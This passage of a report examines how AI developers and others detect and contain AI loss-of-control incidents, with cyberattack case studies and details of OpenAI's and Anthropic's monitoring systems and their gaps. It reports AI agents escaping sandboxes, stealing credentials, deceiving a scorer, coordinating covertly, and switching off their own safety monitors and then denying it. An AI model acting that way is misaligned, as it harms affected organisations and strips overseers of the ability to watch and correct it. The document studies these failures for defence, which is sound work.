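| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 96% | 100 s |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89% | 96% | 110 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 81% | 200 s |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B | 71% | 81% | 376 s |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 69% | 19 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 58% | 17 s |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 62% | 18 s |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 46% | 18 s |

In the staged attack, even the slowest model took less than two minutes per window, so its list would appear within about seven minutes of any step. Every step the models listed had really happened. The better models also connected actions that were legitimate on their own. The attacker had requested a certificate in the administrator's name, received it through an ordinary user's account and used it to log in as the administrator. The system identified this sequence as a takeover.

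Some errors arose before the evidence reached a model. One query kept only the ten most frequent results and dropped the eleventh of the attackers' servers. In the largest malware case, a limit on prompt length held the share of correct answers to 27 per cent, and tripling the limit raised it to 98 per cent. Other errors came from faulty reasoning. GPT-5.2 listed ordinary Microsoft servers among those that might be controlling an infected computer. On questions with several correct answers, 29 per cent of the items it named were on the answer key, compared with 76 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models would probably reason better, but they couldn't recover evidence that the queries had left out.

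These results probably overstate how well the system performs. Cadet and colleagues developed their queries for the kinds of attack in the test and checked them against known attack data. The solutions to the malware exercises are public, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

More importantly, every case contained an attack, so the test can't measure how often a model would report an attack when there was none. A system that checks a network every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If it wrongly reported an attack in 5 per cent of them, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day, each with a plausible written explanation that someone would have to disprove. Studies in working security teams could measure this, but Ndichu and colleagues found such evidence in only a small share of the 87 main studies they reviewed.

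## Does late discovery or slow response decide how an incident ends?

Better alerts shorten an incident considerably only if discovery is the slow part, and people who plan for AI emergencies disagree about whether it is. Some expect the longest delay to come before anyone notices the incident, while others expect it when officials are deciding what to do or governments are negotiating. A bleaker view is that the worst incidents would do their damage before anyone could respond.

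### The rival views

In a paper on preparing for AI crises, Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, argues that discovery is important. It says private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, and governments "cannot coordinate responses to threats they cannot see".

The same paper gives at least as much weight to slow decisions. Chatham House studied the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, and concluded that how much harm a crisis does often depends on how fast people respond. It recommends that governments prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically once an incident meets defined conditions. Officials could then demand data from a company at short notice or temporarily restrict an AI system, within limits that courts would enforce.

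Somani and colleagues find gaps in detection, escalation and containment, but don't rank them. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs matter most, so a company could record an important sign without recognising it. A company that recognised the sign at once might still lose days deciding whether it had an emergency, because the industry has no consistent approach to escalating risks. Somani and colleagues recommend clear escalation procedures, regular drills and containment measures that staff can apply quickly.

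Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, leaves detection out of his framework. He argues that a response should work even when detection works poorly, partly because some incidents could move faster than human decisions. If an AI system isn't working against people, as when many agents compete for the same resource and drain it, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that trip at a preset threshold, like stock exchange trading halts or a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown. People make the decision to cut the system off in advance, so it adds no delay during the incident.

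Gruetzemacher recommends responding to a system that resists with measures of increasing severity, each requiring approval from a higher level. They range from isolating a single system to shutting down electricity and other critical infrastructure. Such a shutdown could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so he would require very high confidence that the threat is real and approval from the top political leaders. He concedes that they may not reach that confidence quickly, so the decision would be deliberately slow in the most dangerous cases.

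International coordination matters if copies of an AI system run in several countries. Gruetzemacher thinks no nation could manage a major incident of this kind alone without violating other nations' sovereignty, and he says that not discussing this is one of his framework's most significant limitations. Chatham House expects multilateral talks to be too slow for an emergency and prefers private lines between decision-makers and agreements that governments draft beforehand. Its example is an amendment to phase down HFCs, a group of gases found in refrigerators, which existed as a full draft years before countries adopted it in 2016. The draft saved time on wording, but governments still took years to agree, so the example is weak evidence that a prepared text makes them act fast.

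On the bleakest view, nobody could manage a loss of control once it had happened. Gruetzemacher attributes this assumption to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He accepts that in some scenarios people could never regain control, but thinks engineers could make these rarer in advance, for example by giving power plants a physical off switch that no software can bypass. The disagreement depends on whether a far more capable system would still face physical and mathematical limits it couldn't get around. No incident so far can settle that, but past cyberattacks can test the more modest claim that damage is sometimes complete before anyone responds.

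### A doubling model

If harm starts at H₀ and doubles every d days, it reaches H₀ · 2^(T/d) when the incident is contained after T days. Saving s days at any stage, whether in detection or response, divides that total by 2^(s/d).

If harm doubles every two days, discovery takes 14 days, and consultation between governments takes another three, harm will have grown to 362 times H₀ by containment. The table shows the effect of halving the length of either stage and compares this with an incident discovered within an hour.

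| Time to discover | Time to consult | Change | Days saved | Harm divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | Halve discovery | 7 | 11.3 |
| 14 days | 3 days | Halve consultation | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 hour | 3 days | Halve discovery | 0.02 | 1.007 |
| 1 hour | 3 days | Halve consultation | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The result only partly supports the argument for discovery. Halving the time to discovery greatly reduces the harm when the incident has been hidden for two weeks, but makes almost no difference when it has been hidden for an hour. However, the model contradicts the claim that a better hotline is wasted after a late discovery. Halving the consultation time divides the harm by 1.7 in both cases. The absolute reduction is larger after the late discovery, at 147 times H₀ compared with 1.2 times H₀ after the early one, because there is already more harm to double by then.

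The length of a stage is also only an upper limit on the time that can be saved there. If better monitoring could cut the 14 days only to 13, it would divide the harm by 1.4. A hotline that cut the three days of consultation to one hour would divide the harm by 2.8, even though consultation was a much shorter stage.

How much earlier discovery would reduce harm depends on how quickly the harm doubles, which nobody has measured for an AI incident. If harm doubled every 30 days, cutting the time to discovery from 14 days to 7 would divide it by only about 1.2. During the attack on Hugging Face, the number of recorded actions roughly halved from Saturday to Sunday, so steady doubling describes that incident poorly.

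### Where the model fails

Harm often comes in steps. If an intruder copies a company's files on day 10, discovering the intrusion on day 11 instead of day 14 saves none of them, while discovering it on day 9 saves them all. OpenAI began its shutdown 5 hours and 34 minutes after its alert on 19 July. Passes to stored secrets were stolen 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and only a shutdown before then would have prevented the theft.

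Some losses are also permanent. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Once a thief has finished copying them, shutting the thief out doesn't undo the theft, so a fast response loses most of its value. Gruetzemacher describes a related danger, in which an AI system hides pieces of its own weights on many consumer devices and restarts itself once people relax their precautions. He therefore wants responders to eliminate the threat before they lift any containment measure. In that scenario, harm could start to grow again after T.

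Stages can also overlap. If engineers need five days to find every copy of an agent, and governments consult for three days in the meantime, cutting the consultation to an hour saves no time.

The formula also leaves out the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Suppose a shutdown causes harm C and would prevent harm L if the alarm were real, and the alarm is real with probability p. The shutdown is worthwhile on average only if p × L is greater than C. When 1 alarm in 100 is real, the preventable harm must be more than 100 times the harm the shutdown causes. An hour of investigation that raises p from 1 to 50 per cent may therefore be worth the harm that builds up in the meantime. Pausing one test does little harm, so it needs far less certainty than cutting off a city's electricity. Gruetzemacher uses a similar rule, under which the damage that justifies a measure should roughly match the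 damage the measure would cause.

### SolarWinds

Three cyberattacks from before the AI incidents can be used to test whether late discovery or slow response decides the outcome. Spies stayed hidden for months in the SolarWinds attack, whereas NotPetya and WannaCry were obvious because they locked people out of their computers.

| | SolarWinds | NotPetya | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | January 2019 (break-in at the company); late March 2020 (first infected updates) | 14 April 2017 (first infected update); 27 June (outbreak) | 12 May 2017 |
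| Early warning that nobody understood | Late May 2020 | 18 May 2017 | None known |
| Discovery | November 2020 | 27 June 2017 | 12 May 2017 |
| Containment | From 13 December 2020; deadline for removing the spies 16 July 2021 | No clear date | Evening of 12 May 2017 |
| Government response | Emergency order on 13 December 2020; Russia blamed in January and April 2021 | Russia blamed in February 2018 | NHS England declares a major incident at 4 pm on 12 May 2017 |

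SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. The most complete timeline of its breach is in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. According to GAO, Russian intelligence entered the company's network as early as January 2019. SolarWinds had previously dated the first suspicious activity to September 2019, so the estimated start moved back eight months as the investigation continued.

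In February 2020 the spies added a hidden program to Orion, and from late March to early June customers downloaded it with ordinary updates. It stayed inactive for about two weeks on each customer's system before collecting information. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received it and that the spies exploited fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. In June the spies, still undetected, removed their code from SolarWinds' systems.

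Two organisations saw part of the attack and misjudged it. Schneier (2023), in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, quotes a Wired report that the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. The department didn't realise how large or important the attack was. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the company blocked the same spies on its own network on 5 October and told SolarWinds, but thought the incident was isolated.

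A security firm found evidence of the wider campaign in November. SolarWinds learned of it from the security company FireEye on 12 December, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*. On 13 December CISA, the agency that protects civilian federal networks, ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion. The infected updates had gone unrecognised for more than eight months, while CISA's order came about a day after SolarWinds heard from FireEye.

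Shortening the delay between the Justice Department's observation and the December order would have prevented the most harm. These spies worked through a limited list of targets, so the harm probably accumulated at a steady rate rather than doubling. If they gathered information at the same rate from late March until mid-December, recognizing the intrusion in late May would have prevented about three quarters of the loss. The true share depends on when they exploited each victim.

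Faster diplomacy would have done little for containment. The US government could give orders to its own agencies without asking anyone abroad, and it would have been negotiating with the attacker's government. It also didn't wait for attribution before starting containment. The agencies leading the response first called the attack likely Russian on 5 January, 23 days after CISA's order, and named the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service in April. The first foreign partner in GAO's timeline is Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which joined in publishing advice about the attackers' methods on 7 May.

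Yet the response wasn't fast overall. Agencies with signs of deeper intrusion had until 16 July 2021, or 90 days from discovery, to finish removing the spies. That date was 215 days after the first order, almost as long as the infected updates had gone unrecognised. An intelligence official told GAO that information sharing was slow because different groups worked at different levels of secrecy, and that people had to pass on by hand what software should have distributed automatically. An international hotline can't reduce these delays, which occurred inside one country.

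Late discovery caused some of the slow response. Of the 12 agencies that gave GAO the lessons they had learned, eight said that gaps in their network and log coverage had kept them from responding quickly. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. On 13 December, a 180-day log went back only to mid-June, after customers had stopped downloading the infected updates, so investigators could no longer use it to see how the intrusion began. Somani and colleagues' warning that late detection can weaken containment is about future AI systems, but the response to SolarWinds also depended partly on when the intrusion was discovered.

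### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, a program called NotPetya began encrypting computers in Ukraine and several other countries. It demanded $300 in bitcoin for each computer, but its makers aimed to destroy data and, according to the Slovak security company ESET, had done all they could to make recovery very unlikely.

NotPetya's victims knew about the attack within hours, but the attackers had been preparing for months. They had broken into M.E.Doc, a financial program widely used in Ukraine, and added a backdoor to its updates. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found it in at least three updates, from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. SecurityWeek reported that M.E.Doc's maker doesn't appear to have known. NotPetya can support either side of the argument, depending on the date chosen for onset. Its detection latency was 74 days if the incident began with the first of these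 updates, but a few hours if it began with the outbreak.

Defenders also had an early warning. On 18 May, three days after the second infected update, the same attackers used M.E.Doc to spread different ransomware, called XData, mostly in Ukraine, according to ESET. Tracing XData to the update mechanism that week would have left up to 40 days to close the route before NotPetya used it. But security software could recognise XData as ransomware without identifying M.E.Doc, one of the country's main financial programs, as its source.

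Once the outbreak had started on 27 June, neither faster discovery nor faster diplomacy could have restored the data. Only measures already in place could help, such as backups the malware couldn't reach. ESET published its analysis of the backdoor a week later, on 4 July. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, more than seven months after the outbreak, which may have mattered for deterrence but was too late to limit the damage. Discovery in the weeks before 27 June could have prevented the outbreak or at least forced the attackers to find another route.

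### WannaCry

WannaCry comes closest to an incident with no detection delay. The ransomware spread on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. That evening a security researcher stopped the spread.

WannaCry checked an unregistered web address and stopped spreading if the address responded. The researcher Marcus Hutchins registered it, which worked as a kill switch in every country at once. He didn't need any government's permission, and he didn't have to know who had written the program, which was only later attributed to a group linked to North Korea. *Health Department told to 'get its act together' after NHS hack report* (Lusher, 2017) reports the audit office's finding that the damage to the NHS could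 have been worse without him.

If WannaCry started on a single machine and reached 200,000 in 24 hours, it doubled 17.6 times, or once every 82 minutes on average. Under the doubling model, a kill switch one hour earlier would have cut infections by about 40 per cent. The real reduction would probably have been smaller, because a program of this kind spreads more slowly as it runs out of vulnerable machines. Even so, a three-day consultation would have finished too late to limit the spread.

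Slow decisions added to the damage WannaCry did in the health service. Chatham House reports that some NHS organisations switched off their systems as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. The health department had a response plan but had never tested it locally, and staff had to use WhatsApp after email went down, according to Computing's *NHS didn't know how to respond to WannaCry, claims National Audit Office*. These problems arose after everyone knew about the attack, so earlier discovery would not have solved them.

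Preventing WannaCry would have saved the most. The attack exploited a known software flaw, and Chatham House considers the whole crisis avoidable. The National Audit Office found that the Department of Health had been warned about cyberattacks on the NHS a year earlier and had some work under way, but didn't respond with a written report until July 2017, two months after the attack. Chatham House puts the cost at 92 million pounds to the NHS and around 8 billion dollars worldwide.

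The kill switch was also a piece of luck. The attackers had built it into their own program, and a more careful group could have left it out. Without it, responders would have had to protect vulnerable computers in 100 countries one network at a time. Coordination would have mattered much more, though mostly among technical experts, who already shared information informally that day.

### When approval or foreign help is the slow step

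Another attack in GAO's report shows how the need for legal authority can delay containment. As early as January 2021, hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security began exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program. Microsoft disclosed the flaws in early March, and on 3 March CISA ordered federal agencies to update or disconnect their servers. But the hackers had left web shells, small scripts for controlling a server remotely, which still worked after an update. On 9 April the Justice Department obtained a warrant to remove web shells from victims' servers in the United States.

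That was 37 days after CISA's order. GAO doesn't say when the department applied for the warrant, so the court may have caused little of the delay. But the threat was public throughout those five weeks, so faster discovery could not have shortened them. The warrant also covered only servers in the United States, while about 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk. A server abroad stayed under the hackers' control until its owner or another government acted.

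Diplomacy becomes necessary when harmful activity continues on machines that only another country can reach and the owners don't stop it. Even then, a technical measure such as WannaCry's kill switch may work across borders without an agreement. The other government also has to be willing to help. If it is responsible for the attack, a call may reduce the risk of retaliation but is unlikely to get the machines switched off.

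Persuading governments to cooperate can take longer than contacting them. China detected the first cases of COVID-19 in 2019, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency in January 2020. Governments all knew about the threat, but they chose very different policies and competed for vaccines. Chatham House attributes the failure to cooperate to national interests, distrust of experts and disputes about the origin of the virus. It expects narrow technical crises like WannaCry to be easier, because experts can do much of the coordinating without top-level political talks. If the two sides disputed the cause of an AI incident, cooperation could be slow even with a good hotline.

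### Conditions for each view

Late discovery decides the outcome when an incident stays hidden for days or longer, harm keeps building, and someone can stop it soon after learning of it. The AI incidents of 2026 mostly fit this description. Developers could switch off their own agents, Hugging Face could cut its network access, and the software registry PyPI could delete a malicious program, all without asking a foreign government. Nearly all of OpenAI's delay, counted from 8 July, came before the alert, so hours of consultation would have added little.

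Delay in deciding on and approving a response matters most when the threat is already visible and the remedy is expensive or legally restricted. This could become the usual case if developers learn to notice incidents within minutes. It would also apply if an AI system had spread through infrastructure people depend on, because stopping it might do as much damage as leaving it running for another day. Governments can shorten this delay by agreeing in advance on who may order a shutdown and on what evidence.

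International coordination determines how quickly responders can contain an incident only if containment requires action abroad that no company, owner or technical measure can provide. None of the AI incidents with known timelines met that condition. An agent that copied itself onto servers in several countries would meet it, and governments would then need a fast way to communicate and a reason to cooperate.

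Prevention matters most when the harm is complete before even the fastest possible response, or when it can't be reversed, as with destroyed data or stolen weights. Discovery can still help if it comes while the attacker is preparing. NotPetya's attackers took 74 days to get from their first infected update to the outbreak. An AI agent that had to gather passwords and tools before doing serious damage would also give people time to notice it, though probably much less.

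## What would let an AI developer notice an incident sooner?

AI developers moved quickly to seal their test environments after the break-ins of 2026. Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do. Better sensors would help, but an alert has to pass through several more steps before the incident stops.

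### One alert, from the log to the shutdown

First, a system records what an agent did. A detector reads the record and raises an alert, and triage determines whether the alert matters. If it does, the person on duty gets a page (an urgent message), investigates, decides what to do and shuts the agent down.

OpenAI's incident of 20 September is the example with the best-documented timing. A model in training reached the internet from a sealed environment through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the agent ran for 2.5 hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.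 If those hours began when the agent got online, at least 132 of the 150 minutes passed after the review had started. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, so much of the delay may have been technical.

In July, by contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's delay came before the alert. How often a detector reads the records makes a large difference at that stage. If incidents begin at random times, the average wait is half the interval between reviews. The table adds this wait to two human response times from alert to shutdown, one hour and the roughly 5.5 hours it took on 19 July.

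| Records reviewed | Average wait for review | Total with a one-hour response | Total with a 5.5-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 12 hours | 13 hours | 17.5 hours |
| Once an hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Every five minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1 hour 2.5 minutes | 5 hours 32.5 minutes |

Moving from daily to hourly reviews saves 11.5 hours on average. Moving from hourly reviews to one every five minutes saves less than half an hour, and a one-hour response then accounts for 96 per cent of the total delay. A developer who already reviews every five minutes gains more from a better on-call rota or a working off switch than from a faster detector.

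These averages assume that the detector recognises the activity at the first review. If it recognises ongoing activity in only half of its reviews, the average wait rises from 12 hours to 36 with daily reviews, and from 2.5 minutes to 7.5 with reviews every five minutes. Frequent reviews therefore make an unreliable detector less of a problem if its mistakes are random. But a detector that an agent has misled once will probably make the same mistake at the next review.

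At OpenAI, a model reviews an agent's work when the agent finishes responding to an instruction and whenever it condenses its earlier work to make room for more. This applies to the company's most advanced training runs and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI doesn't yet limit the time between reviews, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart. Without that limit, an agent that works for hours on a single instruction could do a lot before the first review.

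### What different sensors catch and miss

Sensors on the machines themselves can detect new programs, changes to accounts and attempts to gain more control. OpenAI is adding more of these sensors to its research systems, and they should catch an agent that takes over the machine hosting its sandbox, as agents did on 19 July. They would have been less useful against the message board in May, because the agents wrote to it with a password that OpenAI had given them.

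Alerts on outbound connections work best in a system that shouldn't make any, such as a sealed sandbox. Almost nothing harmless there connects to a public address, so most of these alerts should be real. A sudden rise in outgoing traffic can also reveal that an agent is copying data out. This monitoring can miss traffic that leaves through a permitted service. In July the requests came from OpenAI's own package server, and in September the agent used DNS, which most networked computers need.

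A decoy credential is a fake password or key that gives access to nothing and that no legitimate user has a reason to use. Anyone who tries it is almost certainly using credentials they shouldn't have. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires", a category that includes such decoys. They suit agents that collect passwords, but they work only if the agent tries one. If a developer had hidden 10 decoys among the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July, and the agents had then tried 50 credentials at random, the chance of hitting at least one decoy would have been about 41 per cent. It would be lower if the agents knew which credentials they needed, or could tell that the decoys were fake.

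Chain-of-thought monitoring uses software to review a model's written reasoning along with its actions. It can reveal a plan before any single action looks suspicious, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls it potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The July agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer. But a model's wrong account of its situation can mislead the monitor, as Anthropic found when it tested a monitor on the Mythos 5 case. This kind of monitoring can also become less reliable as models change, since a model may learn to leave its real intentions out of its written reasoning.

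All these methods can raise an alert after a harmful action, but a reviewer that examines actions before they run can prevent it. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions and can block it or ask the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on records of the July attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But it has to judge each action before the consequences are visible, and it may let through a series of small steps that are harmful only in combination.

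A reviewer that can stop work also has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000 and each block ends the task, a legitimate run of 500 actions has a 39 per cent chance of being stopped. Asking a human to confirm an action instead of blocking it avoids this, but the agent has to wait for an answer.

Some warning signs appear only across many runs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how often monitors flag a model's behaviour as training progresses, which helps the company decide whether to continue or change the run. If staff had followed such a measure while training the main model in the July attack, they might have noticed the model's growing tendency to probe forbidden infrastructure before it took the hacking test.

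Searches of old logs can't shorten the incidents they find, but they catch what live monitors missed and supply examples for testing new monitors. They can also be expensive. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack. A weekly search would be most valuable for behaviour its rules already describe, because such behaviour would stay hidden for about a week at most.

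### OpenAI's new coverage and deadlines

Before July 2026, OpenAI already had monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developers want. These monitors mainly covered its employees' coding agents and some training runs. OpenAI acknowledged in October that they were not active during the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

On 18 August, OpenAI set out wider monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more powerful Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

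The system has four layers, so that the most expensive checks run on only a small part of the activity:

- Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. OpenAI sets them to be oversensitive, and also passes on a random 5 per cent of what they don't flag.
- A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. The most advanced training runs and internal Codex work go straight to this layer.
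- An investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code to check the evidence. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention and another for behaviour worth studying.
- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The random sample is a slow backstop for behaviour that the classifiers don't recognise. A single instance has a 5 per cent chance of entering the sample. The behaviour would have to appear about 45 times before the chance of sampling at least one instance reached 90 per cent.

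OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

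The first half hour starts only when a monitor detects something. If reviews are 30 minutes apart, an agent could act for up to 30 minutes before the next review, 30 more before the notification and another 30 before the pause. Even if every part of the system worked as intended, the agent could therefore act for up to 90 minutes plus the time the shutdown takes.

The alert on 19 July fired at 12:03. Under these deadlines, the test should have stopped by 13:03, even if notification had taken the full half hour. That would have been well before the agents stole passes to OpenAI's stored secrets or took over the host machine. If the alert on 27 June had counted as critical, responders would have needed proof that it was a false alarm to let the test continue.

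A deadline doesn't stop an agent by itself. In the September escape, a person was reviewing the case after 18 minutes, well inside the target, but the agent still ran for more than two hours. Automatic termination would help when nobody responds, but only if the shutdown mechanism works. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt all evaluations of a given type across the company. Such tools might also have kept OpenAI from overlooking the last copy of the July models until 29 July.

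Other changes are meant to help people who see something odd and don't know whom to tell. OpenAI is writing down which kinds of behaviour require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can pause work or isolate a system. With such rules, the leaders of incident response might have learned of the message board sooner.

### A test with hindsight

In its August report, OpenAI claimed that the new monitoring would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) gives more detail. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors on, and they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. According to Business Today, this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident.

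It is unclear which escape OpenAI means. The agents first reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July, more than 76 hours before Hugging Face's data began to leak, and "more than 30 hours" would be an odd way to describe that gap. The figure better fits the night of 9 July, when an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and then got past the network controls. If the replay counts from that night, the alert came nearly two days after the agents first got online, but still before the breach.

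The replay is weak evidence about future incidents because OpenAI knew exactly what had happened when it expanded the system. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result. A replay of a single attack can't measure how often the monitors would interrupt harmless work, and it assumes whoever was paged would have acted. OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks and audits of current activity, which could reveal weaknesses that the July records don't.

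The September case is better evidence, since OpenAI didn't know about the escape in advance. Detection within 15 minutes is a large improvement on eleven and a half days. But it is only one case, and a company's reported detection times leave out the incidents it missed. The escape also showed that containment had failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades made after July as insufficient.

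### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's monitoring covered evaluations poorly, especially those in environments run by outside firms, which helps explain why the company overlooked the break-ins for so long. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but says it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A 5 per cent sample, for example, would have had a 5 per cent chance of including any given run with a break-in, and only a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

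By the end of August, Anthropic had installed a real-time classifier. When a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Containment no longer has to wait for a human decision, but the classifier also ends some legitimate runs. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its riskier training environments, and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents.

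Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt live monitoring. The monitor should have a list of the targets and actions that belong to the exercise, and should end any run that goes beyond them. A hacking test looks like an attack, but checking the target's address against the list can show whether it is part of the exercise. To find any open route out of the sandbox, organisers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the test begins.

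Monitoring during use is important partly because tests before release can miss problems. According to Anthropic, its audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that behind the break-ins. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed automated monitors' flags on some flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer.

A detector can also stop covering something without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in a classifier for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, but a classifier that looks for sandbox escapes could develop one too. To catch such gaps, OpenAI plans to use automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

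### Agents that check their own work

The quickest response times come from research on agents that handle their own incidents. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks for harm after an agent acts. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, describes in plain English what counts as an incident, and specifies how the agent should repair the damage. For example, whenever an agent runs code, one rule checks whether a copy of a sensitive file is in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent must delete the copy and confirm that no others remain.

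The agent then abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. Xiao and colleagues tested this on three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes code, one that does household tasks such as heating food, and one that uses a web browser. They gave the agents tasks designed to cause harm and counted only the runs where an incident occurred. The totals in the table add up their results for each type of risk.

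| Agent | Incidents detected | Time to detect | Time to contain and repair | Duration of safe tasks with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 542 of 567 (96%) | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | – |
| Household | 143 of 143 (100%) | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 1.44 times as long |
| Browser | 44 of 47 (94%) | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 1.40 times as long |

On average, detection and repair together took between 17 and 38 seconds. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing these times with dwell times, which cover whole breaches. They start timing when a rule is triggered, so their figures leave out any harm that no rule covers. The researchers wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test sets. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the detection rate fell to 85 per cent for the code agent and 89 per cent for the browser agent.

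The system raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5 per cent, which would be a nuisance for a company running thousands of agents. The browser agent also completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks, so the test provides little evidence of how the system would handle long, successful tasks.

AIR also relies on the agent to report its own mistakes. That may work when an agent has copied a file carelessly, but an agent that is trying to finish a forbidden task has a reason to report no problem. The check also comes after the action, so it can't bring back a deleted file. AIR is better suited to repairing ordinary accidents quickly than to handling an incident like the one in July, when hundreds of agents cooperated to get around restrictions.

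### Costs and blind spots

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The company hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing those models use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If they used half of the total, the overall increase would be about 10 per cent. False alarms also cost money, because a pause can leave expensive hardware idle while staff investigate. A company racing its competitors has an incentive to make its monitors less sensitive or exempt more of its work from monitoring.

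Monitoring can also intrude on privacy. To judge an agent's behaviour, the monitor has to read much of what the agent read, which may include colleagues' messages or a customer's files. Limits on what it may read protect those people but leave gaps in the evidence. If the company keeps copies for later searches, it creates another store of sensitive material that an intruder or an agent could steal.

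The July attack began in a gap in monitoring, and some gaps remain. By October, OpenAI monitored all training, evaluation and other tool use involving models at least as capable as Astra, but only most of this work for less capable models above the level of GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Agents can also switch off the sensors used to monitor them. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app turned off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). In several other cases, agents started software with monitoring switched off. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) also reports that OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were following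 instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid being monitored.

The motive matters little for detection, since the security team receives no alert in either case. Developers can reduce the risk by running monitors where agents have no permission to change them, and by having each monitor regularly signal that it is working. Staff can then treat a missing signal as an alert. To catch software that started without a monitor, they would also need a complete list of what is running, from a source agents can't edit.

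## Can anyone outside the company notice first?

An agent that switches off its own monitor can stop its developer from getting an alert, but the companies whose computers it contacts still have their own logs and might notice an incident that the developer has missed. Outsiders often notice ordinary intrusions, and they told the victim in 34 per cent of the breaches that Mandiant investigated in 2025. With an AI agent, an outsider also has to work out that an agent is responsible and who developed it, because often only the developer can switch it off.

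### What each outsider can see

| Outsider | Can see | Usually can't see | Experience in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
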